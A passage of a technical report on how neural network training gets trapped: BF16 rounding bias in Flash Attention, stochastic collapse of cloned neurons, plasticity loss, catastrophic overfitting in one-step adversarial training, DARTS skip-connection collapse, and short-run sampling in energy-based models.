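Finite precision can stop a search more directly than any of these effects. Bfloat16 (BF16), a number format common in training, has seven binary digits after the leading one, so its numbers between 1 and 2 are about 0.0078 apart. If a weight of 1.5 receives updates of 0.003, each result rounds back to 1.5, and the weight stays there even though the gradient points to a better value. To prevent this, engineers usually keep a 32-bit copy of the weights and use BF16 only for the calculations between updates.

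Those calculations can still go wrong. In *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, Qiu and Yao (2025) traced a failure that users had reported for more than two years. When they trained the language model GPT-2 in BF16 with Flash Attention, the loss exploded after several thousand steps. Flash Attention is a memory-saving way to compute attention, the operation that lets a model combine information from different positions in a text. Clipping gradients to a length of 1 did not prevent the explosion.

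They first located the source of the failure by replaying the training data from a failed run in the same order, with one change at a time. Using Flash Attention only in the second of the model's twelve layers still caused the explosion, and replacing it with standard attention in that layer alone prevented it. Computing the attention output in 32 bits for just six of the layer's twelve attention heads, the units that carry out attention in parallel, also prevented it.

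The error begins when attention adds up weighted values from different positions. The largest weight is exactly 1, and several positions can share it. If their values are negative and similar in size, their sum often needs one more binary digit than BF16 has, which puts it exactly halfway between two numbers the format can store. Tiny contributions from other positions then push the sum past the halfway point, toward the more negative number. Without them, the rounding rule would treat halfway cases evenly and the errors should cancel. In one example, the true sum was −4.70399, just past the midpoint (−4.703125) between the BF16 numbers −4.6875 and −4.71875, so it rounded to −4.71875. Errors like this repeatedly made the output too negative.

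This bias reaches the weights through a shortcut in the gradient calculation, which reuses the rounded output. Each position T in the text contributes an error to the gradient that consists of a number e_T multiplied by a matrix built from two vectors. Qiu and Yao found that these matrices were very similar across positions and training steps. If R stands for the common matrix and s for a constant, the total error is roughly

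sR Σ e_T.

The numbers e_T were mostly positive, because the rounding errors tended to have the same sign as the gradients they multiplied. If each of 1,024 positions contributes an error of the same size, the total is typically about 32 times one error when the signs are random, but 1,024 times when they all agree. Over 100 steps, the ratio between the two totals grows from 32 to 320. The accumulated error enlarged the weights in the direction R until training broke down.

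To check this explanation, Qiu and Yao changed the calculation so that tied weights are less than 1. The change would make no difference in exact arithmetic, but it removes the bias. A small GPT-2 model then trained for 600,000 steps without an explosion, with two optimisers, and a medium-sized one did the same for 100,000 steps. They caution that they analysed one particular failure, and that larger models and other number formats need further study.

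They describe the failure as a vicious cycle between the rounding errors and the similar matrices. Their experiments convincingly show that the rounding bias is necessary for the explosion, and their calculations explain how the bias reaches the weights. A cycle would also require the larger weights to increase the bias or make the matrices more similar, which is less clear. Even without that feedback, a constant bias in a constant direction would accumulate until training failed.

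If the cycle is real, it amplifies itself, unlike the edge of stability. It shows no sign of selection, because no patterns compete to hold the search. Also unlike Wentworth's demons, it throws training off course instead of keeping it in place. One could test for the cycle by training in 32 bits and adding a constant error along R, as large as the error in the BF16 run before the weights began to grow. If the loss exploded at about the same step, accumulation alone would explain the failure. If it exploded much later or not at all, the growing weights must have been increasing the error.

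## Can the noise of minibatches trap training?

So far noise has mostly helped the search escape, because a random push can carry it over a ridge that exact gradients would never cross. But minibatch noise varies in strength, and near certain states it fades along the directions that lead out. It can then hold the search in a place that exact gradients would leave. Calculations and small simulations show this clearly, but the evidence from large networks is harder to interpret.

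### States that gradient updates cannot leave

*Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) defines an invariant set as a set of parameter values that training by gradient updates cannot leave once the parameters are exactly in it, whatever the step size or sequence of minibatches. Frozen units and cloned units both create such sets.

A frozen unit is a neuron whose gradient is zero on every example, like the ReLU neuron mentioned earlier whose input is negative for all the training data. Such a neuron stays frozen in the first layer as long as the data stay the same, but in a deeper layer, changes in earlier layers can alter its input and make its gradient nonzero again.

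Cloned units are neurons in the same layer with the same incoming and outgoing weights. Because their weights match, they produce the same output for every input and receive the same gradient, so each update keeps them identical. Minibatch noise can't separate them, because both learn from the same minibatch. The network behaves as if it had one neuron fewer. A hidden layer of 100 neurons contains 4,950 pairs, and each pair has its own invariant set.

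Two neurons with random starting weights will practically never be exactly equal. For ordinary training, it therefore matters more whether the search approaches an invariant set and whether it can move away once it is near.

### How easily do clones separate?

After long training on earlier tasks, a network often learns a new task more slowly than a fresh network would, a problem called loss of plasticity. In *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025) attribute it to training getting trapped in sets of parameter values where units are frozen or cloned. They prove that gradient descent and SGD cannot leave these sets, and that momentum and Adam cannot either if their stored averages are equal for all the copies when the cloning begins.

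The theorem also covers clones whose individual weights differ. Suppose neurons p and q are clones and both feed into neurons r and s. If r weights them by 0.7 and 0.3, and s weights them by 0.3 and 0.7, then r and s receive the same total input, and p and q receive the same total error signal. All four connections get the same gradient, so the sums of the weights stay equal and the clones persist.

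To test this, Joudaki and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 for 20 passes through the data, doubled their width by copying every unit, and rescaled the weights so that each copy behaved exactly like its original. They then trained the wider networks for another 500 passes. Under both SGD and Adam, the copies kept behaving like their originals, and the extra width went unused.

A different kind of noise often made escape easy. In simple fully connected networks, adding random noise of about 1 per cent of the gradient's length for one step was enough to start separating the copies. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, also separated them, because it can switch off one copy and leave the other on. Vision transformers also left the set after a small disturbance, but stayed close to it.

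These results fit the theorem, since added noise and dropout affect the copies differently, while a minibatch affects them identically. But they weaken the claim that clones make loss of plasticity irreversible. If a tiny disturbance starts an escape, the loss must fall in at least some directions away from the set, and near-copies should then drift apart on their own. By this report's grades, exact clones are a trap whenever the network needs the missing neuron, but they are not a self-reinforcing loop, because staying there doesn't make escape harder.

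### How noise can hold the search on a hilltop

Chen and colleagues showed why near-copies may not drift apart. The effect comes from random multiplication and appears even in a single coordinate.

Let x be the distance from an invariant set at x = 0, such as the difference between two nearly identical neurons. Suppose each minibatch gives a loss of ½hx², where h is −9 for half the minibatches and 7 for the other half. With a step size of 0.1, an update multiplies x by 1 − 0.1h, which is either 1.9 or 0.3. The average of h is −1, so the full loss is −½x², which peaks at x = 0. Exact gradients would multiply x by 1.1 at every step and take it from 0.001 to 1 in 73 steps.

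The average factor under minibatches is also 1.1, but hardly any run follows the average. One step of each kind multiplies x by 1.9 × 0.3 = 0.57, so the typical factor per step is √0.57, or about 0.75. After 100 steps, the average of x over very many runs has grown nearly 14,000-fold, while in a typical run x has shrunk more than a trillionfold. A few runs with long streaks of 1.9s account for almost all of the average. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the runs that start at 0.001 ever reach x = 1, compared with up to about 1 in 5 of those that start at 0.1.

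This is a self-reinforcing loop. The closer the search is to the invariant set, the less likely it is to escape, and the longer it stays nearby, the closer it usually gets. Gradient flow has no such loop because it always moves outwards on this hill.

Chen and colleagues derived a condition for it by approximating SGD with a continuous random process. In one dimension, the set attracts the search when

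S + ½ηV > 0,

where S is the average curvature at the set, η the step size, and V the variance of the curvature from one minibatch to the next. In the example S is −1 and V is 64, so the hilltop should attract the search when η is above 1/32, or about 0.031. Working directly with the two factors gives almost the same threshold, 0.032. With smaller steps, the typical factor is above one and the search rolls off the hill. Larger minibatches help in the same way, because V falls as the batch grows.

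### Collapse in image classifiers

Chen and colleagues call this attraction stochastic collapse. They looked for it in two standard image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. After at least 100,000 training steps, many layers contained large clusters of neurons with nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights. Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons, as the condition predicts.

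Batch size matched the formula less well. Doubling the batch should have the same effect as halving the learning rate, but in the experiments it changed the number of independent neurons in complicated ways. Noise is therefore probably only part of the explanation. Joudaki and colleagues propose another part that doesn't depend on noise. Late in training, a classifier tends to compress its features until it represents examples of the same class almost identically, and this may also produce duplicate neurons.

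The collapsed networks also may not have missed anything useful. In further experiments, Chen and colleagues kept the learning rate at 0.1 well after the training loss and test accuracy had levelled off, then cut it to 0.01. The longer they waited before the cut, the fewer independent neurons remained and the better the final accuracy on new images. They explain this with a simple linear model in which the noise suppresses weak patterns in the data and spares strong ones. The weak patterns are often accidents of the training set, so a network does better without them. A collapse that is a trap in terms of training loss can therefore improve performance on new data.

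The same model suggests that training stays trapped for some time after the cause is removed. Cutting the learning rate can turn an attracting set into a repelling one, but the parameters then have to move away from it, starting from wherever the noise has left them. If their distance from the set grows at a constant exponential rate, reaching a distance of 1 takes twice as long from one millionth as from one thousandth.

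I see no selection here, in the sense that Wentworth's idea requires.

A network can be in many of the sets at once, because merging one pair of neurons does not stop another pair from merging.

### When useful inputs become rare

In the hilltop example, a modest cut in step size frees the search. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity*, describe a trap against which smaller steps help much less. Their network has two ReLU units and six parameters:

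f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x).

Here σ is the ReLU function, and the input x is a random point on a disk. Training starts with a source task whose correct output is a single ReLU, so both units come to point in the same direction. It then switches to a target task whose correct output is the distance of x from the centre. This task requires units that point in opposite directions, so that each covers half the disk. Two aligned units cannot get the loss below 0.59, while opposed units can reach about 0.19. Zhao and colleagues count a loss of 0.4 as recovery.

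Each unit is on for half the disk and off for the other half. If the angle between the units is δ, one is on while the other is off only in two thin wedges, which contain a fraction δ/π of the inputs. On all other inputs, the update treats them alike. Weight decay shrinks all the weights, but the gradient restores only what the two units have in common, so the difference between them gets smaller.

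An input in a wedge has a different effect, because it updates one unit and not the other. It changes the angle by an amount on the order of η/b, where b is the batch size, however small the angle is. Exact gradients average over all inputs, so they always include this rare but strong push. On average, the push makes the angle grow at a rate of 2/π, or about 0.64 per unit of time, where time is the number of steps multiplied by η. Weight decay of strength λ = 0.05 reduces this rate only to 0.59. When a minibatch has no inputs in the wedges, the push is absent and the angle shrinks at a rate of about 0.05.

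Pretraining on the source task makes the wedges thinner. Their angle shrinks in proportion to e^(−λT), where T is the length of pretraining, so it halves about every 14 units of time. Under gradient flow this causes little delay, because the angle grows back much faster than it shrank. The delay is about 0.085T, or 34 units of time after 400 units of pretraining.

### One useful input, or none

For SGD, what matters is how many inputs will ever fall in the wedges. Each step draws b inputs, and each has a chance of δ/π of being useful. Until one turns up, the angle keeps shrinking, so the chances at later steps form a decreasing series. The expected total over all future steps is about

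bδ/(πλη).

Zhao and colleagues call the quantity bδ/η the disagreement budget. With b = 16, η = 0.001, λ = 0.05 and an angle δ of 10⁻⁵, the budget is 0.16. The expected number of useful inputs over the whole of the remaining training is then about 1.02, and the chance of getting at least one is about 64 per cent. At an angle of 10⁻⁶, the expected number is about 0.1 and the chance about 10 per cent.

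Waiting for a useful input soon stops helping, because the angle halves about every 14,000 steps. If the angle stayed at 10⁻⁶, such an input would turn up about once every 196,000 steps, and waiting would be enough.

This closely matches the rising barrier calculated at the start, and the angle is the parameter that changes the barrier. With an angle of 10⁻⁵, the chance of a useful input begins at 0.051 per unit of time, which corresponds to a barrier of height 3. The barrier rises by 0.05 per unit of time.

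Simulations agree well with the estimate. With a step size of 0.01, 63 per cent of runs recovered on a budget of 0.16 and 8 per cent on a budget of 0.016. No run recovered after about 112 units of time, although the runs continued to 450, so taking more steps at the same batch size did not help. Increasing the batch size from 1 to 64 at an angle of 10⁻⁴ raised the share of runs that recovered from 8 to 94 per cent.

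In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues pretrained 64 networks with SGD and then trained each on the target task for 200 units of time, once with minibatches of 16 and once with exact gradients. The step size was 0.001.

| Length of pretraining | Recovered with minibatches | Recovered with exact gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 of 64 | 64 of 64 |
| 100 | 64 of 64 | 64 of 64 |
| 200 | 59 of 64 | 64 of 64 |
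| 300 | 20 of 64 | 64 of 64 |
| 400 | 7 of 64 | 64 of 64 |

Both runs in each pair started from the same weights, so the network's ability to represent the answer cannot explain the difference.

### What the theorem says

The theorem covers SGD in both phases. Once pretraining is longer than a multiple of log(b/η), SGD fails on the target task with high probability for a time of order e^(c/η), where c is a positive constant. Without pretraining, networks with the same starting weights succeed within a fixed time. Halving the step size roughly squares the guaranteed failure time. The theorem doesn't give a value for c, so we can't use it to predict how many steps a particular run would stay trapped.

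For any fixed length of pretraining, SGD with small enough steps recovers just as gradient flow does. As the steps shrink, the failure persists only if pretraining gets longer, but a little extra pretraining is enough to offset a large cut in step size. In the simulations, half the runs failed after 242 units of pretraining with a step size of 0.004, and after 295 units with steps a sixteenth as large.

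The proof applies to a set of starting weights that random initialisation produces just over 1 per cent of the time. The effect therefore does not need perfectly tuned weights, but the proof does not establish whether it occurs with the other 99 per cent of initialisations.

Trapping requires weight decay. Without it, the angle shrinks only in proportion to 1/T during pretraining, and in simulations without it on the target task, runs kept recovering for as long as the simulations continued. With an angle of 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 16, 29 per cent of runs recovered at λ = 0.01 and 4 per cent at λ = 0.05. Joudaki and colleagues suggest that weight decay may instead break the symmetry between clones, but it cannot do so for two neurons with identical weights that decay at the same rate, since both shrink by the same fraction. Weight decay may still help in other ways, and Zhao and colleagues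 note that it preserves plasticity in other settings.

They also confirmed that the kind of noise matters. They added a tiny random push to the weights after every step, starting from the case in which 4 per cent of runs recovered. When each unit got its own push, recovery rose to 23, 89 and 100 per cent as the noise increased. When both units got the same push, it rose only to 10 per cent at the highest noise level. This agrees with the cloning experiments, where noise freed the copies by affecting them differently.

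### Would a wider network escape?

The two-unit model is a self-reinforcing loop and the best example so far of the kind of barrier Wentworth described, which rises because the search has not yet crossed it. The rising barrier follows from ReLU units, weight decay and sampling, all common in practice, whereas DaemonicSigil built the adjustable hills in by hand. Zhao and colleagues did, however, choose the two tasks to bring the barrier out.

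A wide network has more ways to recover. Its other neurons may learn the target task while one pair stays aligned, and Zhao and colleagues leave open when rare disagreements would limit such a network. Suppose it contains several aligned pairs, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of separating, and that it recovers if any one of them separates. With seven pairs, the network has a better than even chance of recovering.

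The pair that is worst at holding the search determines the outcome, which is the opposite of what happens in a loop with selection. A model with only one pair cannot show selection.

### Slow progress or a plateau?

Larger networks do lose plasticity, but in the early evidence this loss does not look much like a trap. In *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained reinforcement learning agents on tasks built from image datasets that rewarded an agent when its action matched an image's class. Every 5,000 steps, they copied the network and trained the copy for 2,000 steps to fit new, randomly generated targets.

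Copies from later in training improved more slowly throughout, and their loss fluctuated more. If they had been stuck in poor local minima, their loss should have fallen at first and then levelled off at a high value. Lyle and colleagues concluded that the loss landscape had become harder to navigate. In the terms used here, this is a barrier of slow progress. Whether it traps training depends on how long training continues, and the test lasted only 2,000 steps.

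They also compared 128 agents to see whether frozen units, large weights or low-rank features explained the loss of plasticity. Each measure correlated with higher plasticity in some tasks and lower plasticity in others, and plasticity often fell without any frozen units. This is good evidence against a single universal cause, but frozen units could still be the cause in particular runs. In one of their experiments, a sudden change of labels made Adam take such large steps that most of the network's ReLU units stopped responding.

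Later work gives invariant sets a larger role. Joudaki and colleagues trained four types of network on a sequence of 40 small image-classification tasks and found that frozen or duplicate units became more common as training accuracy fell. In another experiment, they switched halfway from SGD to a method that replaces the least useful neurons with new ones. The features became more varied again and the loss fell. This supports the view that a lack of varied features was limiting the network, though new neurons may help for other reasons.

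Noise may also contribute in reinforcement learning. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that

 on a hard task, in which a simulated four-legged robot learns to run, noisier observations made severe loss of plasticity more common, and most runs that failed to learn had lost nearly all of it. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* describes noise and plasticity loss as reinforcing each other. However, this noise affects what the agent observes, not which examples land in a minibatch, and many agents failed under high noise with only mild plasticity loss.

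None of these experiments shows that the mechanism in the two-unit model causes plasticity loss in large networks. That model predicts a plateau, since its trapped runs stay at a loss of about 0.6, but Lyle and colleagues saw slower learning. The 40-task experiment allowed only 500 steps per task, too few to tell whether a network had stopped learning or was learning slowly. Training on the later tasks for much longer, with small and large batches from the same starting weights, would help to tell which.

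## What happens when training relies on a cheap inner search?

Some training methods use nested optimisation, in which they run an inner search (a smaller optimisation or sampling procedure) before each update and calculate the update from its result. Because the inner search runs at every training step, it has to use little compute, so it often misses the right answer. The outer gradient then contains no information about what the search missed, and it can even push the parameters towards values that make the search miss more.

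The best-documented example is adversarial training, which teaches image classifiers to withstand small, deliberate changes to their input.

### An attack that takes one step

Many image classifiers fail when someone alters the pixels too slightly for people to notice. Adversarial training looks for the most harmful small change to each training image and then trains on the changed image. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, write the problem as

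min_θ Σᵢ max_δ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ), with no entry of δ larger than ε in size.

Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its correct label, f_θ the network with weights θ, ℓ the loss and δ the change to the image. A common value for ε, the limit on the size of δ, is 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. The inner search chooses δ to maximise the loss, and the outer search chooses θ to minimise the resulting loss.

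Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) note in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that computing the true maximum is NP-hard, so in practice everyone approximates it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) calculates the slope of the loss at the original image and moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recalculates the slope each time, often from several random starting points. Training with PGD takes several times as much computation as training with FGSM.

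FGSM finds the true maximum if the slope is the same everywhere within the limit. Suppose instead that δ is a single number between −1 and 1, and the loss is

ℓ(δ) = 0.2 + 0.1δ + 3·max(0, −δ − 0.3).

The slope at zero is 0.1, so the one-step search moves right to δ = 1 and finds a loss of 0.3. The true maximum is 2.2, at δ = −1. The loss rises steeply only below δ = −0.3, and the slope at zero doesn't reflect this rise. Taking more steps from zero would still lead to δ = 1, because the slope stays at 0.1 all the way there. Random starts would help. 35 per cent of them fall below −0.3, so ten starts would find the maximum about 99 per cent of the time.

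If we replace the 3 with a parameter k, the one-step search finds 0.3 whatever k is, so the outer gradient doesn't push k down. An exact search would find 0.1 + 0.7k for any k above about 0.29, so training would lower k. If a larger k helps the network elsewhere, even slightly, training with the one-step search raises k, and the true worst case gets worse while the measured loss falls.

The outer gradient can also reward distortion directly. Suppose δ runs from 0 to 1 and the loss is 0.5 + δ − cδ². The one-step attack always lands on δ = 1, where the loss is 1.5 − c, so raising c by 1 lowers the measured loss by 1. At c = 1.4, the measured loss is 0.1, below the unchanged image's 0.5. But the loss still peaks at about 0.68 between the two points, and raising c further lowers this peak only about an eighth as fast as it lowers the measured loss.

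So training may fail to penalize a distortion that misleads the inner search, as with a large k, or may reward it, as with a large c. Researchers disagree about which happens in real networks.

### How researchers found the collapse

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) compared a one-step attack with a multi-step attack on Inception v3, a large image classifier. On the ordinary network, the one-step attack reached on average 19 per cent of the loss that the multi-step attack found. After one-step adversarial training, it reached only 7 per cent. The average size of the slopes grew from 0.10 to 0.17, so vanishing slopes do not explain the drop. Instead, the loss now curved so sharply near each image that the slope was a poor guide to the loss further away.

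The training had weakened the attack itself as well as the network's response to it. Images altered using the slopes of the ordinary Inception v3 fooled a different, undefended classifier 39.2 per cent of the time, compared with 31.1 per cent for images altered using the slopes of the adversarially trained version. To remedy this, Tramèr and colleagues also trained the network on images altered using the slopes of other, fixed networks, which its training cannot distort.

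In 2020, Wong and colleagues showed that training on a one-step attack could produce real robustness if the attack started from a random point near the image. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with ε at 8/255 and tested them with a 50-step attack from ten random starts. The classifier trained without a random start got 85.18 per cent of ordinary images right and 0.00 per cent of attacked ones. Adding the random start raised accuracy on attacked images to 44.01 per cent, and training took 12 minutes, compared with 69 for training on a seven-step attack. But when they increased the step size to 16/255, robustness fell to zero again, a sudden loss they called "catastrophic overfitting".

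Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked one such collapse. Around the 23rd pass through the data, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1 per cent to zero, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5 to 86.7 per cent. They also measured gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the slope at an image and the slope at a random point nearby. It is 1 when the two slopes point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one pass, so FGSM's single step no longer had a useful slope to follow.

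They found that a random start raised the largest workable ε from 6/255 to 9/255 but didn't prevent the collapse beyond that, and at 10/255 robustness was zero. They argued that a random start helps mainly by making the average change smaller. When they stopped training before any collapse, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 reached 45.35 per cent robustness, almost the same as the 45.60 per cent with a random start. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports the same collapse with a different one-step attack, so it isn't specific to FGSM.

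### Does the distortion feed itself?

When c was 1.4 in the curve above, the attack made the image easier to classify. Researchers call an image like this an abnormal adversarial example. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a few of them appear before the collapse, when the network is only slightly distorted. Penalizing them prevented the collapse.

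In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) describe a feedback loop in which training on abnormal examples tends to distort the loss further, which produces more abnormal examples. They also tested a collapsed network with FGSM steps of various sizes. Its accuracy stayed high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255, as one would expect if training had lowered the loss where the attack lands but not between there and the original input.

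The evidence that this is a self-reinforcing loop is fairly good, because the penalty interrupts a particular link in it. But the penalty could also work by smoothing the loss in general. A cleaner test would remove abnormal examples from training without adding a penalty.

The smallest network in which Andriushchenko and Flammarion found a collapse had one layer with four filters, which are small patterns of weights that slide across the image. One filter turned into an edge detector that amplifies pixel noise. It kept its direction until the end of training but grew much larger, as did its outgoing weights, while the other three filters did not. Setting that filter to zero brought gradient alignment back up from 0.08 to 0.71. The filter's size is therefore a barrier-altering parameter. As it grows, the inner search finds less, so training is under less pressure to restore robustness.

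The experiment doesn't show that the filters competed to mislead the attack, though one filter outgrowing three others looks a little like selection. In deep networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find particular filters responsible. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, found unusually large weights in collapsed networks and prevented the collapse by penalising them. But when Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, restored the 20 per cent of a network's weight arrays that had changed most, robustness rose only from 4.3 to 13.3 per cent, compared with 40.9 per cent before the collapse. If the distortion is this widespread, it is hard to identify separate patterns that could compete.

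The collapse depends on the data as well as the inner search. In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) caused it by giving images extra features that help classification but are not enough for robustness.

Teymourian and colleagues report that most one-step methods cannot recover once a network has collapsed. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share, which may be one reason these methods cannot recover.

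One-step training gets trapped in the collapsed state, but some other methods can escape it from the same weights. Zhao and colleagues trained collapsed networks on unaltered images for a single pass, then returned to adversarial training. With ε at 16/255, all three runs finished with about 34 per cent accuracy under a ten-step attack, compared with zero without that pass. The researchers warn that the collapse tends to return afterwards.

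### Rewarded or merely unpunished?

Pan disputes that training benefits from the collapse in robustness. He saved a network's weights and a running average of them every 100 batches. In the 100 batches around the collapse, robustness to a ten-step attack fell from 44 to 11 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary images rose from 73 to 80 per cent. He then measured robustness and training loss along straight lines from the averaged weights to the current ones. After the collapse, robustness fell by 69 to 77 per cent along these lines, but the training loss stayed within 7.5 per cent of its usual level and was no lower at the current weights than at the averaged ones.

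Pan concludes that no barrier separates the robust and collapsed states, and that the weights drifted sideways off a plateau. This drift corresponds to a change in the parameter k, which does not affect the one-step loss. If he is right, the collapsed network persists because there is no slope for training to follow back to the robust state, and "exploitation" is too strong a word for how it collapsed.

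His measurements are convincing evidence that there is no barrier, but weaker evidence that there is no reward. His training used label smoothing, which trains the network to give the correct class only about 60 per cent of the probability. With ten classes, the loss then cannot fall below about 1.5, while random guessing gives 2.3. A 7.5 per cent change in a loss of 1.8 is about a sixth of the range between these values, which is not negligible. Averaged weights also often have a lower loss than the weights that went into the average, which could hide a gain at the other end of the line.

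Pan also finds that plain FGSM training drifts with a persistent bias, which eventually shifts the running average too. Noise alone would have no consistent direction, so the bias suggests that something else is also moving the weights. The doubling of FGSM accuracy in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run suggests the same. Collapse may well begin as drift that the training loss doesn't penalize, and that starts to lower the loss once the attack begins to fail.

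Pan describes how a common remedy can reward a network for flattening exactly the direction that the attack uses. The remedy penalises the difference between the network's outputs before and after the attack, and it has this effect if the "before" point is the attack's random starting point. Pan reports that this "masking feedback loop" destroys robustness, although one of his listed runs with this setup still reached 49.85 per cent.

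### Remedies

Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed GradAlign, which adds a penalty when the slope at an image differs from the slope at a random point nearby. It makes training about three times slower than plain FGSM. It prevented collapse in their experiments, including at 16/255. When Zhao and colleagues tested it at 16/255, all three runs finished with no robustness. The two groups used different training set-ups, so GradAlign may need conditions that Zhao and colleagues' set-up lacked.

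Newer methods try to keep the inner search reliable with little extra computation. Teymourian and colleagues compare the slope used for the attack with the slope at the attacked image, both of which training has already computed. In one run, the agreement between the two slopes began to fall around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. Their method, SORA, uses a similar comparison to shorten the attack's step when the loss is too curved for a long one, and it varies the step at random from pixel to pixel. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, SORA reached 35.54 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. N-FGSM, an older method that adds more noise, reached 1.90 per cent.

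They attribute much of this success to varied attacks, but their own ablation suggests that the length of the step matters more. Robustness to a ten-step attack was 45.56 per cent with the full method, 45.35 per cent without the random variation, and 17.23 per cent without the adaptive step. This agrees with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's earlier finding that randomness matters little once the step is short enough.

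Pan instead monitors training with a stronger search, a ten-step attack that measures robustness on 1,000 held-out images once per pass through the data. If robustness has dropped more than 8 points below its best value, the weights are reset to their running average. Pan combines this with penalties that keep outputs on ordinary and attacked images close together. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs without the resets collapsed to about 7.5 per cent under AutoAttack, compared with none of four with them, though Pan points out that so few runs cannot rule out a collapse rate as high as 53 per cent. The table lists his results alongside published ones from the same benchmark, as percentages correct under AutoAttack with ε at 8/255.

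| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 37.28 | 16.62 |
| One step, random start | 43.09 | 21.42 |
| One step with GradAlign | 47.99 | 25.37 |
| One step with Pan's penalties and resets | 50.45 | 27.15 |
| Several steps, averaged weights | 50.49 | 26.90 |

Plain one-step training scores above zero here because the benchmark keeps each run's best saved weights, which usually predate the collapse. On CIFAR-100 no reset occurred, so the penalties account for the whole gain. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) presents a method that takes 1.02 times as much compute as plain FGSM training. A variant with a noisy start and a similar penalty reached 49.62 per cent on CIFAR-10, but the paper gives no separate compute figure for it. An inner search that uses little compute can therefore work nearly as well as one that uses much more,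 if something keeps the loss smooth enough for it.

### Architecture search that fills up with shortcuts

A similar problem occurs when engineers use gradient descent to design a network. Differentiable architecture search, or DARTS, trains one large network, the supernet, in which every connection mixes several candidate operations. One candidate is a skip connection, which passes its input on unchanged. Each candidate has a share of the mixture, and the shares add up to one. At the end, engineers build the final network from the candidates with the largest shares.

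*DARTS+* (2019) describes the search as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the weights that minimise the training loss for the current shares, and the outer problem is to find the shares that minimise the loss on separate validation data. Training the weights fully after every change in the shares would take far too much computation, so DARTS alternates between short updates to the weights and to the shares.

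In long searches, skip connections tend to dominate, and the final network performs poorly. *Fair DARTS* (2019) reports four searches with different random seeds in which the number of dominant skip connections kept growing. According to *DARTS-* (2020), skip connections are candidates for the final network and also help gradients pass through the supernet. They can therefore gain a larger share because they make the supernet easier to train.

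An early lead could grow in DARTS because of how it mixes its candidates. A convolution's weights receive a gradient proportional to the convolution's share of the mix. If that share falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the gradient falls to 40 per cent of its previous size, other things being equal. The convolution then learns more slowly, looks worse on the validation data and loses more of its share. *Single-DARTS* (2021) argues that the collapse is irreversible because the gap between the candidates keeps widening.

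*Adaptive Channel Allocation for Robust Differentiable Architecture Search* (2022) reports that test error closely followed the percentage of skip connections in five ordinary DARTS searches. In searches without skip connections, performance stayed consistent however long the search ran. This is good evidence that skip connections cause the decline in performance in longer searches, but it doesn't show that they are selected because they deprive the other operations of gradient.

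Of the cases in this section, DARTS comes closest to a loop with selection, because its candidates compete and the leader can hold the others back by reducing their gradients. But engineers designed the competition, and the skip connection may win mostly because it helps the supernet. One could test this by giving every candidate's weights a gradient of the same size, whatever the candidate's share. If skip connections still took over, reduced gradients would not be the main reason.

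### Samples that never settle

In the third case, the inner search draws samples. An energy-based model gives every image a number called its energy, and images with lower energy are more probable. Training lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images sampled from the model. The sampler usually starts from noise and takes many small steps towards lower energy, with some randomness in each. Only a long run gives samples that match the model's probabilities, but practitioners often use much shorter runs.

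A model of a single number x shows the consequence. Let the energy be ½(x − m)², so that m is the most probable value, and suppose that the real data average 1. The sampler starts at 0 and, on average, closes 1 per cent of its remaining distance to m at each step. After 100 steps it has covered 63 per cent of the distance. Training raises m until the samples have the same average as the data, which happens at m = 1.58. The model is then wrong, because a much longer sampling run would produce samples that average about 1.58 instead of 1.

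*On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models* (2019) reports the same pattern in two dimensions. Short MCMC runs produced samples that resembled the data, but the model did not learn a valid probability distribution. When the runs were long enough to converge, the learned energy closely matched the true distribution.

Training gets trapped at m = 1.58, even though m = 1 describes the data better. The push on m weakens as m rises and reaches zero at 1.58, so this is not a self-reinforcing loop.

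### Is this just a different objective?

One could object that the outer search works correctly in all these cases. One-step adversarial training minimises the loss under a one-step attack, and a collapsed network makes that loss very low. Tramèr and colleagues call the collapsed solution a global minimum of the one-step problem and compare it to reward hacking. On this view, a better outer search would only reach the collapsed solution sooner.

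That is true of the outer search, but the one-step loss comes from an inner search. Training uses this loss in place of the true maximum, and the two objectives would be the same if the inner search were exact. In the example with k, an exact search would make training lower k without anyone rewriting the goal. Reward hacking is different, because the cleaning robot's scoring rule stays wrong however well the robot searches.

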